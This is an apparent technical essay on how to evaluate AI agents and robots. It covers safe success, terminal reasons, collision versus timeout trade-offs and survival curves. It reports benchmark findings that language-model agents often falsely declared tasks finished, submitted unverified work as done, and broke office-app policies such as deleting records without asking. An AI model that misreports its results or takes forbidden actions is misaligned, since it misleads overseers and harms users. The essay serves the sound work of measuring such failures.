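The benchmark's main metric counts an episode as a success only if the model meets every goal without a violation. Excluding episodes with violations lowers the success rate only from 39.7% to 39.0%, because the models rarely completed a task unsafely. Most violations occurred in episodes that failed anyway, so the rate of safe successes doesn't reflect them.

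Gemini 3.5 Flash and Qwen3.7-Max each had 219 episodes and almost the same number of safe successes (130 and 129), but Gemini had one unsafe episode and Qwen had 21. A copilot that takes a forbidden action may make the emergency worse, which is more serious than leaving the pilot to finish the checklist. Yuan and colleagues therefore publish the share of "safe but incomplete" episodes. The models had neither the emergency procedures nor a tool for looking them up, so some of the violations probably reflect missing knowledge of the particular aircraft.

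*ST-WebAgentBench* (Levy, Wiesel and colleagues, 2024) attaches 3,057 policies to 375 tasks in three office web applications. One policy might require the agent to ask the user before deleting a customer record, and another might forbid it to invent a bank account number. The completion rate is the share of tasks finished, and "completion under policy" is the share finished without violating any policy.

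| Agent | Completed | Completed without violation |
|---|---|---|
| AgentWorkflowMemory | 34% | 20% |
| WorkArena-Legacy | 26% | 15% |
| WebVoyager | 12.8% | 10.3% |
| Average | 24.3% | 15.0% |

About 38% of the completed tasks therefore involved a violation, compared with 2% in the cockpit. The type of rule probably explains much of the difference, since an agent can delete a record without asking and still complete the task. The share of tasks completed cleanly fell from 18.2% with one policy to 7.1% with five or more, although the overall completion rate barely changed.

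Levy and colleagues attribute WebVoyager's small gap to the agent seldom getting far enough for the policies to apply, so the gap is not a sign of caution. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) report a more extreme example in *AGIBenchmark*, which tests 15 language models on 24 household, office and technical tasks. The tasks' rules forbid certain actions, so a model that does nothing obeys them all. Nemotron 3 Nano, one of the smallest models, had a perfect score for obeying the rules but completed none of the tasks.

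The ST-WebAgentBench figures are also more lenient than ordinary outcome rates. Each agent had three attempts per task and needed only one success, so a task could count as cleanly completed even if the agent broke a policy in the other two. When Levy and colleagues required all three attempts to succeed without a violation, the rates fell to between 2% and 5%. All three agents ran on GPT-4o, a model from 2024, so these rates are weak evidence about current agents.

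### When the agent declares that it has finished

A language-model agent often ends its own episode by announcing that it is done. This creates another overlap, because the agent can finish the task without announcing it, or declare itself done while the task is still incomplete.

*Done, But Not Sure* (Chen, Fang and colleagues, 2026) measures whether an agent completes a task separately from whether it also reports the result correctly. The agents act in simulated houses, see only what a robot's camera would show, and aren't told whether an action worked. They have to find objects, switch things on or off, or move items around, and then end the episode with a report such as "success", "on" or "closed". World completion, W, is the share of episodes in which the task condition holds at the end. Benchmark success, B, also requires a correct report. If the agent reaches the step limit without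 reporting, the episode doesn't count as a benchmark success, even if the task condition holds.

Each of 20 models ran 1,000 episodes. Doubao-Seed-1.8 and InternVL3.5-38B finished nearly the same number of tasks (W was 40.4% and 39.9%), but B was 37.1% for Doubao and 17.4% for InternVL. InternVL met the goal in 399 episodes, but in 201 of them it never reported and ran out of steps. It mostly kept walking around the house, so a longer step limit probably wouldn't have helped much.

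Other models reported success too readily. Claude Sonnet 4 ended 69.9% of its episodes with a false report, and GPT-5.4 did so in 54.0%. Across the ten models that Chen and colleagues analyzed in detail, between 65% and 88% of false claims of success came when the agent had made no measurable progress. The gap between W and B doesn't reveal these false reports. It was only 4.1 points for Claude Sonnet 4, because a model that finishes few tasks can leave only a few finished ones unreported.

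To test whether the agents reported badly because they kept getting stuck, Chen and colleagues told them after each action whether an object had been out of reach or the path blocked. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which already reported reliably, gained 13.9 points in W and 13.0 in B. Claude Sonnet 4's rate of false reports fell by 23.0 points, but its rate of running out of steps without reporting rose by 8.5 points, and B rose by only 0.9. InternVL bumped into far fewer obstacles but gained only 1.5 points in B. These last two models had trouble largely with recognizing or announcing the end of the task.

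False declarations also account for many failures of robot arms under language-model control. Wen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *RoboRSI*, compared their system with others on 600 simulated episodes each. Their success counts and failure percentages give roughly these totals:

| System | Successes | Declared done too early | Other failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maestro | 198 | 257 | 145 |
| OpenETA | 231 | 244 | 125 |
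| RoboRSI | 297 | 30 | 273 |

OpenETA and Maestro tended to stop as soon as a tool reported that the gripper had released the object. RoboRSI checks afterward that the object is where it should be. Compared with OpenETA, it had about 214 fewer premature declarations of success but only 66 more successes, so its other failures more than doubled. According to Wen and colleagues, these mostly ran out of budget while the robot was trying to recover. An evaluator who tracked only truncation would have rated RoboRSI worse than OpenETA, but a visible failure is usually better for the robot's owner than a false report of success. The checks may not explain all of the difference, because RoboRSI also revised its skills from one episode to the next and the other systems didn't.

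AGIBenchmark contains a similar test for office software. In 360 episodes, the software was set to return an unclear status for the first attempt at an important operation, such as a booking. The operation would take effect in only half of these episodes. The agents received the unclear status in 310 episodes, and in 235 of those they neither managed to check the result nor successfully tried again. They still submitted their work as finished in 214 of the 235. The operation had not taken effect in 116 of the 235, and none of those 116 met the goal.

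### Success at any moment or at the end

Chen and colleagues judge a task by the state of the room when the episode ends, while under Meta-World's rule, success at any step counts. Suppose a robot arm puts a cup on a shelf at step 80 and knocks it off at step 120. The episode is a success under Meta-World's rule but a failure if the check happens at the end.

If episodes continue after the goal is met, the share that meet the goal at some point is at least as high as the share that meet it at the end. The difference is the share of episodes in which the agent reached the goal and then lost it. Running the same episodes for longer can't lower the first share, but it can lower the share that meet the goal at the end by giving the arm more time to hit the cup. If the environment stops at the first success, the two shares are equal and the evaluator doesn't learn whether the cup would have stayed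 on the shelf.

When the purpose of a task is an event, such as ringing a doorbell, an episode can count as a success if the success condition holds at any step. A task such as putting a cup on a shelf should count as a success only if the cup is still there at the end. Evaluators can easily log both the first step at which the condition held and whether it held at the last step, so readers can see how often the agent undid its work.

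An evaluation can use different rules for success and safety. AeroCopilotBench checks its goals in the final state of the cockpit but its safety constraints over the whole episode. This makes sense because a pilot can correct a wrong fuel setting in time to land, but the engine still ran on the wrong setting for a while.

### When the equipment fails

An infrastructure failure can interrupt an episode after something important has happened. If the delivery robot touches a person at 4 seconds and the simulator crashes at 10, the evaluator doesn't know whether the robot would have arrived, but deleting the episode would also delete the record of the contact.

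Zhu and colleagues decided how to treat such cases before collecting their 1,080 episodes. Software assigns each episode exactly one terminal reason from the logs, and a separate program scores whether the agent met the goal and obeyed the rules. Episodes that end because of the model's behavior or an exhausted budget always count in the denominator. If the server or the harness fails, or the reason remains unclear, they rerun the episode once with the same random seed and keep both records. If it still can't be scored, they calculate the success rate twice, treating the episode first as a failure and then as a success.

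The episodes ended as follows:

| Terminal reason | Episodes |
|---|---|
| The agent submitted its work | 823 |
| The agent replied with text and used no tool | 165 |
| The agent was repeating itself | 35 |
| Output limit for the episode | 23 |
| Reply cut off before any action | 12 |
| Limit on requests to the model | 11 |
| Tool command that the server couldn't read | 11 |
| Infrastructure failure | 0 |

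The rule for reruns therefore never had to be used. But Nemotron 3 Nano was a borderline case. Of its 72 episodes, 64 ended with a text reply, and 60 of those replies were tool commands in a format that the server software didn't recognize. The rule counted them against the model, which had used a readable format at other times, but one could just as well blame the server. If all 60 had been successes, the model's success rate would have been 83% instead of 0%, so the test shows very little about its ability to do the tasks. Readers can work this out only because Zhu and colleagues published the terminal reasons and looked at the replies behind them.

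Evaluators who drop infrastructure failures without saying so assume that the lost episodes would have gone like the others. This is often wrong because equipment has more time to fail during a long episode. Suppose an agent solves 50 easy tasks in 5 minutes each and times out after an hour on each of 50 hard ones. Its true success rate is 50%. If the server has a 1% chance of failing each minute, it interrupts about 5% of the short episodes and 45% of the long ones. Dropping the interrupted episodes leaves about 48 successes and 27 timeouts, for a success rate of about 63%.

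Counting the interrupted episodes as failures without saying so gives 48%, which happens to be close. But if the agent had solved the long tasks and failed the short ones, the same practice would give 27%. Counting interruptions as failures also makes results depend on the state of the equipment. An agent can score lower than its competitor because it was tested in a week with many equipment faults, and repairing a server can raise an agent's score even though the agent hasn't changed.

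In the example with 50 easy successes, rerunning each interrupted episode once would still leave about ten hard tasks without a result. The success rate among the scored episodes would be 56%. Zhu and colleagues' two calculations would give a range of 50% to 60%, which is less precise but requires no assumption about the missing episodes.

Rerunning an episode can give a different result, and the evaluator may be tempted to keep the better one. An agent that succeeds 40% of the time would appear to succeed 64% of the time if the evaluator ran every episode twice and kept the better result. Eleven AGIBenchmark episodes accidentally ran twice with the same seeds during a handover between rented machines. The two runs were identical in the three pairs that stayed on one machine. All eight pairs that ran under different graphics-driver versions diverged, and three of them had different terminal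 reasons. The researchers kept the copies specified by an assignment table they had drawn up before the runs.

Equipment can also fail without ending an episode. An AGIBenchmark laptop went to sleep for about 40 minutes mid-episode because someone had closed its lid. The model then continued, and the episode stayed within its time limit. Zhu and colleagues kept the episode's score, recorded the pause and left the episode out of speed comparisons.

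## What do collision and timeout rates show about robots in crowds?

A robot crossing a busy lobby may hit someone if it pushes ahead, or run out of time if it waits for a clear path. A robot that never moved would have a collision rate of 0% and a timeout rate of 100%, so neither rate means much without the other.

Roboticists call excessive waiting the "freezing robot problem". Trautman (2013), in *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds*, attributes it to the planner, the software that chooses the robot's path. In a complex enough crowd, the planner classifies every way forward as unsafe, and the robot stops or makes unnecessary maneuvers. People get through such crowds because they make room for each other. *Robot navigation in dense human crowds* therefore proposes that robots anticipate this cooperation when planning.

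Mundane (2026), in *MPPI Planning with Gaussian Based Human Cost Function for Social Navigation*, measured both kinds of failure in a simulated corridor, where a robot had 20 seconds to reach a goal 14 metres away. Neither of the two planners he compared involves learning. Both sample 512 possible movements for the next four seconds and favor the ones with the lowest cost. The basic planner treats each person as standing still. The predictive planner forecasts where each person will walk and adds a heavy cost for getting in the way. Each row covers 100 trials:

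| Pedestrians | Planner | Success | Collision | Timeout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Basic | 78% | 22% | 0% |
| 1 | Predictive | 93% | 0% | 7% |
| 4 | Basic | 29% | 71% | 0% |
| 4 | Predictive | 78% | 0% | 22% |
| 7 | Basic | 18% | 82% | 0% |
| 7 | Predictive | 41% | 0% | 59% |

The basic planner never timed out, and the predictive one never collided. Two rows have the same 78% success rate, but the failures are all collisions in one and all timeouts in the other. With seven pedestrians, the predicted danger zones covered so much of the corridor that the robot often waited. The absence of collisions is probably partly due to the simulation, because the pedestrians walked in straight lines or circles and the planner predicted their positions with the matching formulas.

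### A policy that almost never times out

The robot in *TASC* has the opposite problem. Researchers at the Technical University of Munich trained its policy with PPO in 10,000 simulated copies of a walled room, 10 metres on each side. Each episode had zero to ten pedestrians, who walked back and forth across a circle so that their paths kept crossing. The robot had to reach a goal three to seven metres away. It could drive forward at up to 1 metre per second and turn on the spot, but it couldn't reverse because its sensors face forward. It gathered the equivalent of 150 days of experience in about nine hours of training.

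For each pedestrian, the policy receives an estimated time to collision, which is the gap divided by the speed at which it is closing. If a person is 2 metres from contact and the gap shrinks by 1 metre per second, the estimate is 2 seconds. During training, the robot loses reward whenever the lowest estimate falls below 2.5 seconds.

The researchers then evaluated the finished policy in 10,000 episodes at each of three crowd sizes, which is enough to estimate every rate to within about one percentage point:

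| Pedestrians | Success | Pedestrian collision | Wall collision | Timeout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 93.4% | 4.5% | 1.9% | 0.3% |
| 7 | 89.2% | 8.6% | 2.2% | 0.3% |
| 10 | 78.8% | 17.4% | 3.6% | 0.4% |

The rows add up to slightly more than 100% because of rounding and because about one episode in a thousand met two stopping conditions in the same step and counted under both.

When the number of pedestrians rose from five to ten, the success rate fell by 14.6 points. More frequent collisions with pedestrians account for 12.9 of those points, while timeouts hardly changed. An evaluator who looked only for freezing would conclude that the robot handled ten pedestrians almost as well as five, although it collided with a pedestrian in about one episode in six.

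A low timeout rate can mean that the robot is no longer reacting to people. In one test, the researchers replaced every time-to-collision estimate with the value that means "no threat". With ten pedestrians, the timeout rate fell to 0.0%, but collisions with pedestrians rose to 56.5% and success fell to 41.7%. The robot was driving into people ahead of it at about 0.7 metres per second.

### Similar success rates, different failures

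The researchers also trained a policy with exactly seven pedestrians in every episode. With ten pedestrians, its success rate was almost the same as that of the policy trained with varying crowds:

| Crowd in training | Success | Pedestrian collision | Wall collision | Timeout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 7 | 79.1% | 15.4% | 3.6% | about 2% |
| 0 to 10 | 78.8% | 17.4% | 3.6% | 0.4% |

In 10,000 trips, the policy trained with seven pedestrians would have about 200 fewer collisions with people and 150 more timeouts. Most building managers would probably accept that trade, but they would have no reason to prefer either policy if they saw only the success rates.

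In tests with five pedestrians, the policy with the higher success rate also hit pedestrians more often. The policy trained with varying crowds succeeded in 93.4% of episodes and hit a pedestrian in 4.5%, compared with 89.3% and 3.5% for the policy trained with seven pedestrians. The seven-pedestrian policy succeeded less often mostly because it hit walls in 6.0% of episodes, compared with 1.9% for the other policy. The researchers trained the seven-pedestrian policy only once, so another training run might give a different mix of outcomes.

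*End-to-End Safe Social Navigation via Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Perception* (Van Der Meer, Garulli and colleagues, 2026) compared ten policies in simulated rooms with people and obstacles, and two of them also had nearly equal success rates. DIR-SAFE, a learned policy, succeeded in 73.2% of episodes, and MPPI, the type of planner that Mundane used, succeeded in 73.0%. DIR-SAFE collided with a person or an obstacle in 5.6% of episodes and timed out in 21.2%, while MPPI collided in 0.5% and timed out in 26.5%.

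### A stopping rule that caused more collisions

An obvious way to reduce collisions is to make the robot stop when someone gets too close. The Munich researchers tested this by setting the robot's forward speed to zero whenever the lowest time-to-collision estimate fell below a threshold. These are the results with ten pedestrians:

| Threshold for stopping | Success | Pedestrian collision | Timeout |
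|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 78.8% | 17.4% | 0.4% |
| 0.5 seconds | 79.8% | 16.4% | 0.5% |
| 1.0 seconds | 76.0% | 19.8% | 0.9% |
| 1.5 seconds | 68.0% | 25.2% | 4.1% |
| 2.0 seconds | 52.9% | 30.9% | 14.0% |

The strictest rule nearly doubled the collision rate because the simulated pedestrians walked into the stopped robot. They steer around the robot only when it is within 2 metres and roughly in front of them, and they don't slow down for it. A robot that waits also spends longer in the crowd, which presumably gives more people a chance to hit it.

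The collisions that occurred without a stopping rule fit this explanation. In the ten-person crowd, the person was approaching faster than the robot in 78% of them. The robot was moving slower than 0.2 metres per second in 38%, and it was within the person's field of view in 94%. *TASC* concludes that most of these collisions were pedestrians walking into a robot they had seen. The 17.4% therefore depends on how weakly the simulated people yield as well as on how the robot drives.

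Restricting a robot's movements works better with static obstacles than with pedestrians. Van Der Meer and colleagues compared a basic learned policy with a version that limits the robot's speed and turning to keep it from hitting static obstacles. The second version also chose its actions from a different type of distribution. It reduced obstacle collisions from 12.6% to 1.5% of episodes, while timeouts rose from 0.9% to 5.4%. Success rose from 86.3% to 92.9%, because the extra timeouts offset less than half of the reduction in collisions.

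The behavior of the simulated people can reverse the split between collisions and timeouts. Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *HiCrowd*, built 500 test episodes from ETH-UCY, a collection of recorded pedestrian movements. In one version, simulated people had the same starting points and destinations as the recorded ones but avoided the robot. In the other, the people repeated their recorded movements as if the robot weren't there. Each cell gives the rates of success, collision and timeout, in that order:

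| Navigation method | People avoid the robot | People ignore the robot |
|---|---|---|
| SARL | 78%, 0%, 22% | 24%, 71%, 5% |
| ORCA | 77%, 0%, 23% | 61%, 26%, 13% |
| MPC | 98%, 0%, 2% | 76%, 9%, 15% |
| HiCrowd | 100%, 0%, 0% | 88%, 12%, 0% |

SARL is a learned policy, and ORCA is a geometric rule that assumes each party will do half of the avoiding. MPC plans a short path at a time, and HiCrowd combines it with a learned policy that follows groups of people heading in a useful direction. All of SARL's failures were timeouts when people avoided the robot, but more than nine in ten were collisions when people ignored it. MPC had more collisions and more timeouts when people ignored the robot, so the two don't always trade off. Real pedestrians probably fall between these two behaviors.

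The same experiment shows that a robot can time out while still moving. When people avoided the robot, ORCA and SARL timed out at almost the same rate, but ORCA's robot was stationary for 1.3% of the time steps and SARL's for 5.1%. ORCA's average path was 40 metres, about twice HiCrowd's 19 metres, so many of ORCA's timeouts probably came from long detours. Trautman's definition of freezing covers both stopping and unnecessary maneuvers, but an engineer would need to know which was happening.

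### How the reward affects the split

*TASC* traces the robot's few timeouts and many collisions to the same incentives. During training, the robot earns 50 points for reaching the goal and loses 50 for hitting a person, hitting a wall or timing out. If s is the success rate, the average of these final rewards is

50s − 50(1 − s) = 100s − 50.

This depends only on the success rate, so these rewards give the robot no reason to prefer a timeout to a collision.

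Suppose a robot faces a narrow gap between people. Driving through gives it a 70% chance of success and a 30% chance of a collision, while waiting gives it a 60% chance of success and a 40% chance of a timeout. If success earns 50 points and either failure loses 50, driving through averages 20 points and waiting averages 10. If a timeout loses only 10 points, waiting averages 26 and becomes the better choice.

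Other parts of the training discourage waiting. The robot earns a small reward for moving forward, and the discount factor of 0.995 applies 60 times per second, so the 50 points for success lose half their value if the robot arrives 2.3 seconds later. The timeout penalty may matter less than its size suggests, because at a timeout the training algorithm also adds the estimated value of continuing. The researchers call their explanation the most plausible, but they didn't retrain the policy with a smaller timeout penalty to test it.

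Van Der Meer and colleagues used a reward with different priorities. Their robot earned 1 point for reaching the goal and lost 0.5 for hitting a person, 0.05 for hitting an obstacle and nothing for timing out. The three versions of their own policy hit people in at most 0.3% of episodes, hit obstacles in about 2% and timed out in 2.6% to 4.0%. The larger the penalty for a failure, the less often it happened. This fits the Munich researchers' explanation, but it isn't a controlled test, because the rooms, robots and pedestrians were also different.

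A heavier penalty for collisions might not be enough in the Munich simulation, where standing still doesn't protect the robot. The researchers think the simulation also needs pedestrians who yield realistically and an explicit limit on the collision rate. They consider a temporary stop safer than a collision among real people, so they don't recommend aiming for the low timeout rate in deployment.

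Their robot has not yet had to avoid real people. When the researchers tested the physical robot, they gave it the positions of five virtual pedestrians and halved its speed. The simulated room had no groups, sudden reversals or narrow corridors. The main evaluation also did not include an empty room, where six of eight policies that the researchers retrained for another experiment stood still. All eight moved normally when at least one pedestrian was present, so tests with five to ten people would not have revealed the problem.

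### Timeout rates missing from earlier papers

*TASC* lists the published results of earlier crowd-navigation methods, most of which have no timeout rate:

| Method | Pedestrians | Success | Collision | Timeout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CADRL | 5 | 78.0% | 22.0% | Not reported |
| LSTM-RL | 5 | 95.0% | 3.0% | Not reported |
| SARL | 5 | 100.0% | 0.0% | Not reported |
| RGL | 5 | 96.0% | 2.0% | Not reported |
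| SafeCrowdNav | 5 or 10 | 98.6% | 1.4% | Not reported |
| MODSRL | 5 | 99.8% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| MODSRL | 10 | 95.0% | 3.4% | 1.6% |
| MODSRL | 15 | 87.4% | 7.8% | 4.8% |

For LSTM-RL and RGL, the success and collision rates leave 2% of episodes unaccounted for. These may have been timeouts, but concluding that requires assuming that episodes could not end in any other way. For the other three methods without a timeout rate, success and collision add up to 100%, which leaves little or no room for timeouts.

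The larger gap in the table is that it has results for CADRL, LSTM-RL, SARL and RGL only with five pedestrians, so it can't show whether they would freeze in a larger crowd. MODSRL had no timeouts with five pedestrians but timed out in 4.8% of episodes with fifteen. In a second, randomized environment, its timeout rate was 12.8% with ten pedestrians and 38.2% with fifteen.

The Munich robot also can't be fairly ranked against these methods, because the test conditions differed. In the earlier tests, pedestrians either could not see the robot or responded to it only in danger, and there were no walls. Pedestrians can see the Munich robot, but it turns slowly and can hit a wall. With five pedestrians, its successful trips took 8.9 seconds on average, compared with 11.1 for MODSRL, but it travelled only about 6 metres instead of 8.8, so it was slower per metre.

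SARL shows how much such differences can matter. Its 100% success rate in the table comes from the paper that introduced it, but Zhu and colleagues measured 78% or 24% on ETH-UCY, depending on whether people avoided the robot. The simulations and robots differed, so these results don't contradict each other.

### Why each episode must run to its own end

The Munich researchers could have distorted their results by counting episodes differently. Suppose 10,000 copies of a room run in parallel, and each restarts as soon as its episode ends. Half of all episodes end in a collision after 5 seconds, the other half time out after 20 seconds, and an evaluator counts every episode that finishes within a 20-second window.

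After 5 seconds, 5,000 copies have collided and restarted. Half of these collide again at 10 seconds, adding 2,500 collisions. Another 1,250 follow at 15 seconds and 625 at 20 seconds, for a total of 9,375. By then, only the 5,000 timeouts from the first round have finished. Collisions therefore make up 9,375 of the 14,375 counted episodes, or 65%, although the true share is 50%. Doubling the window to 40 seconds would only reduce the figure to about 60%.

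The same mistake would have made the Munich robot's timeout rate look lower than it was, because its successful trips took 9 to 10 seconds on average while a timeout takes 20. The researchers prevented this by counting only each copy's first episode, a rule they added after an earlier workshop version of the paper.

Evaluators who need several episodes from each copy of the environment can fix the number in advance. The *Evaluation Helper* in Stable-Baselines3, a reinforcement learning library, divides the requested episodes among the copies before it starts, so a copy with short episodes finishes early and can't contribute extra results.

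### Results from much denser crowds

Zhang, Xu and Aggarwal (2026), in *Don't Freeze, Don't Crash*, tested robots among 11 to 21 pedestrians in an arena of only 3 by 3 metres. A collision doesn't end the episode, so the researchers count safe successes separately from episodes with a collision and from timeouts. They ran 500 episodes per method at each crowd size. These are some of the safe success rates:

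| Method | 11 pedestrians | 15 pedestrians | 19 pedestrians | 21 pedestrians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PSS-Social | 96.2% | 94.8% | 93.6% | 86.4% |
| LSTM-RL | 91.2% | 85.8% | 80.8% | 74.8% |
| ORCA | 95.2% | 92.8% | 83.6% | 74.8% |
| SARL | 47.0% | 34.0% | 16.6% | 9.8% |

The researchers trained their own learned policy, PSS-Social, with 11 to 16 pedestrians, so the last two columns test it in larger crowds than it was trained on. It reached the goal in more than 98% of episodes at every crowd size. This means that with 21 pedestrians, fewer than 2% of episodes can have timed out, and in at least 11.6% the robot reached the goal after a collision. This supports the same reading as the Munich results, because a policy that keeps moving can reach its goal almost every time and still hit more people as the crowd grows.

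LSTM-RL and ORCA tied at 74.8% with 21 pedestrians. Zhang and colleagues report that ORCA froze more as the crowd grew, even though it had exact information about everyone's position and speed. They show the split between collisions and timeouts only in a chart, so readers can't compare the two methods' exact rates. SARL had many collisions and also froze more as density rose, further evidence that a robot can get worse in both ways at once.

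The rates change in the same direction in both papers, but comparing them doesn't tell us which robot is safer. Zhang and colleagues' densest crowd had 2.33 people per square metre, about 23 times the density of the Munich room with ten pedestrians. Yet PSS-Social had a safe success rate of 86.4%, compared with 78.8% for the Munich robot. Pedestrians as wide as those in Munich would have covered about two-thirds of the floor in Zhang and colleagues' small arena, so their simulated people were presumably much smaller.

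## How can success, failure and time be shown on one curve?

Successful trips in *TASC* took 9 to 10 seconds on average, so with a limit of 10 seconds instead of 20, many of them would have timed out. A success rate therefore applies only to the time limit used to measure it. If evaluators record when each attempt ended, they can show the result for every limit up to the one they used.

They do this with a time-to-success curve. Let T be the time an attempt takes to succeed. The curve is

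F(t) = P(T ≤ t),

the share of all attempts that have succeeded by time t. The success rate at a limit τ is the single point F(τ).

Suppose a robot arm gets ten attempts to put an object on a shelf, with a limit of 60 seconds each. It succeeds after 10, 20 and 40 seconds. It drops the object out of reach after 15 and 30 seconds, and the other five attempts time out. F(t) starts at 0%, rises to 10% at 10 seconds, 20% at 20 seconds and 30% at 40 seconds, and then stays flat. With a 30-second limit, the same arm's success rate would have been 20%. Another arm might succeed three times, each after 55 seconds. Its success rate at 60 seconds would also be 30%, but its curve would show that it is much slower.

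### Attempts that stop before the limit

The five timeouts are censored, because nobody knows whether or when the arm would have succeeded. The evaluator watched all five runs for the full minute, so they can still count successes at any time up to 60 seconds.

Counting no longer works if observation stops at different times. If a power cut ends one attempt after 25 seconds, the evaluator still knows that 25 seconds were not enough. The Kaplan-Meier estimator, which medical researchers have used since 1958, keeps such an attempt in the count for as long as someone was watching it. At each time tᵢ when a success occurs, let nᵢ be the number of attempts still under observation just before, and dᵢ the number that succeed. The estimated share that has not yet succeeded is

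S(t) = ∏ (nᵢ − dᵢ)/nᵢ, multiplied over all success times tᵢ ≤ t,

and F(t) = 1 − S(t). The method assumes that the censored attempts would have gone like the ones that were still running.

### Why a drop must stay in the count

It is tempting to treat the two drops as censored too, since observation stopped there as well. The calculation would then run as follows:

| Time | Attempts in the count | Factor | Not yet succeeded |
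|---|---|---|---|
| 10 s | 10 | 9/10 | 90.0% |
| 20 s | 8 | 7/8 | 78.8% |
| 40 s | 6 | 5/6 | 65.6% |

This gives a success rate of 34.4%, although the arm succeeded in three of ten attempts. When an attempt leaves the count, the estimator splits its weight equally among those still running. After the drop at 15 seconds, eight attempts share that attempt's 10%, so the success at 20 seconds counts for 11.25%. After the second drop, the success at 40 seconds counts for 13.125%. An arm that dropped nine objects after 5 seconds and placed the tenth after 10 would have an estimated success rate of 100%.

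The 34.4% instead estimates how often the arm would succeed within a minute if it could never drop anything and the dropped objects had gone like the rest. An engineer considering a better gripper might want to know this. But the data can't confirm that the dropped objects would have gone like the rest, because they may have been the slippery ones. *Competing risks data in clinical oncology* calls the equivalent assumption in medicine untestable.

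Registries of artificial hips have the same problem. *Statistical analysis of arthroplasty data*, a guide for these registries, warns that censoring deaths overestimates the risk of a second operation, because a patient who has died can no longer need one. A drop likewise rules out success, so the attempt has to stay in the count as one that never succeeds, with an infinite time to success (T = ∞).

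The error is small when such endings are rare. In *Robotic vs. laparoscopic inguinal hernia repair in patients with chronic kidney disease* (2026), fewer than 2% of patients died within six months. Censoring the deaths raised the estimated rates of five complications by 1.1 to 1.9 percentage points and didn't change which type of surgery had the higher rate.

### A curve for each ending

Statisticians call endings that rule each other out competing risks, and they give each one its own curve, the cumulative incidence function. Alberge, Varoquaux and Abécassis (2026), in *The Loss or the Architecture?*, define it for an ending k as

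Fₖ(t) = P(T ≤ t and the ending is k),

where T is now the time of whichever ending comes first. Satagopan, Ben-Porat and colleagues (2004), in *A note on competing risks in survival data analysis*, estimate it in two steps. First they calculate S(t), the share of attempts that have not ended in any way, with the Kaplan-Meier formula. Then, at each time tᵢ, they multiply the share still running just before by the fraction of running attempts that end in k, and add up the results:

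Fₖ(t) = Σ S(tᵢ₋₁) × dₖᵢ/nᵢ, summed over all tᵢ ≤ t.

For the ten attempts, this gives:

| Time | Ending | Running just before | Fraction that ends | Succeeded so far | Dropped so far | Still running |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 s | Success | 100% | 1/10 | 10% | 0% | 90% |
| 15 s | Drop | 90% | 1/9 | 10% | 10% | 80% |
| 20 s | Success | 80% | 1/8 | 20% | 10% | 70% |
| 30 s | Drop | 70% | 1/7 | 20% | 20% | 60% |
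| 40 s | Success | 60% | 1/6 | 30% | 20% | 50% |

The last three columns add up to 100% in every row, so the identity for outcome rates holds at every moment of the evaluation. Separate Kaplan-Meier curves don't add up to 100%. They would give 34.4% successes and 23.8% drops, which together with the 50% still running would total 108%.

### Average times when some attempts never succeed

The arm's three successes took 23.3 seconds on average. This average ignores the other seven attempts, and it would have improved to 15 seconds if the arm had dropped the object it placed at 40 seconds. *A Schema Bounded Language Model for Refining Robot Policies* (2026) reports completion times for successful runs only, alongside a success rate over all 90 runs of each configuration. This is reasonable in this case because the data contain only one timeout.

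The restricted mean time includes every attempt. It is the area between the curve and 100%, up to the limit τ:

RMST(τ) = ∫₀^τ (1 − F(t)) dt.

If every attempt has the same limit, this equals an ordinary average in which each success counts as its own time and every other attempt counts as the full limit. For the arm, it is (10 + 20 + 40 + 7 × 60)/10 = 49 seconds. *ACAP* (2026), a paper on coding agents that control robots, uses the same rule with a limit of 30 minutes. If an agent gives up after two minutes, the attempt counts as 30 minutes, so quick failures don't make the agent look fast.

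The choice of limit can dominate the result. *OSCAR* (2026), which studies robots that decide whether to wait for an obstacle to move, counts each failed episode as 3,600 seconds. One more failure in every 100 episodes can therefore add up to 36 seconds to the mean, and the paper attributes one competing method's poor average to this rule.

Avoiding a common limit creates other problems. Hu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Learn the Task, Not the Schedule*, count each failure of a two-armed robot as twice the policy's own mean time for successes. In one simulated test, a policy that succeeded in 2% of 50 trials had a penalized time of 8.1 seconds, which looks better than the 10.6 seconds of a policy that succeeded in 44%. The first policy's only success was quick, so each of its 49 failures added little time. If each failure had counted as 60 seconds, the averages would have been about 59 and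 37 seconds. The penalized time is also undefined for a policy that never succeeds, whereas its restricted mean time equals the limit.

When the curve shows time to failure, longer times are better. In *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents*, Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung (2026) ran language-model agents 84,540 times on a task where they could take a small reward at once or hold out for 20 steps to get a larger one. Giving in ended the run and counted as failure. Runs that reached step 20 were censored, though this was the best possible result. The restricted mean time to failure was 16.5 steps.

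### PhAIL, a test on real robot arms

The company Positronic Robotics launched PhAIL, the Physical AI Leaderboard, in March 2026, and Arkhangelskiy (2026) described its method in *PhAIL* in May. A robot arm moves wooden spoons, towels, scissors or batteries from one bin to another, with a time limit of 30 seconds per item. The evaluation covered four publicly available policies: OpenPI π0.5, NVIDIA's GR00T N1.6, ACT and Hugging Face's SmolVLA. Arkhangelskiy trained all four on the same 449 demonstrations with their default settings, so the results provide little evidence of how good each could become with careful tuning.

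The dataset has about 995 episodes. In 396 of them, a person steered the same arm by remote control to provide a human reference. Software chose at random which policy ran next and didn't tell the operator, who could intervene only by triggering a safety stop. These measures protect the comparison from changes in the setup. GR00T's completion rate was 35.6% when the external camera and the destination bin were on opposite sides of the workspace, and 57.8% when they were on the same side. That difference is larger than the gaps between the leading policies.

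Each episode contains several placements, and the clock restarts after each one. An attempt has T = ∞ if the arm loses the item outside the workspace or drops it and doesn't recover it, or if the operator triggers a safety stop. If time runs out, the unfinished attempt is censored. This matches the treatment of the ten attempts above.

| Policy | Drops outside the workspace, per placement attempt | Safety stops, per episode |
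|---|---|---|
| OpenPI | 4.2% | 4.5% |
| GR00T | 3.5% | 2.9% |
| ACT | 5.7% | 0% |
| SmolVLA | 4.9% | 12.2% |

Timeouts were much more common, ending 64% to 89% of episodes, depending on the policy. The table's columns have different denominators, so they can't be added to the timeouts to give outcome rates. The paper's main results table also lists different safety-stop rates, including 2.0% for ACT and 18.6% for SmolVLA, without explaining the difference. SmolVLA needed the most safety stops by either count.

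### Three summaries, three leaders

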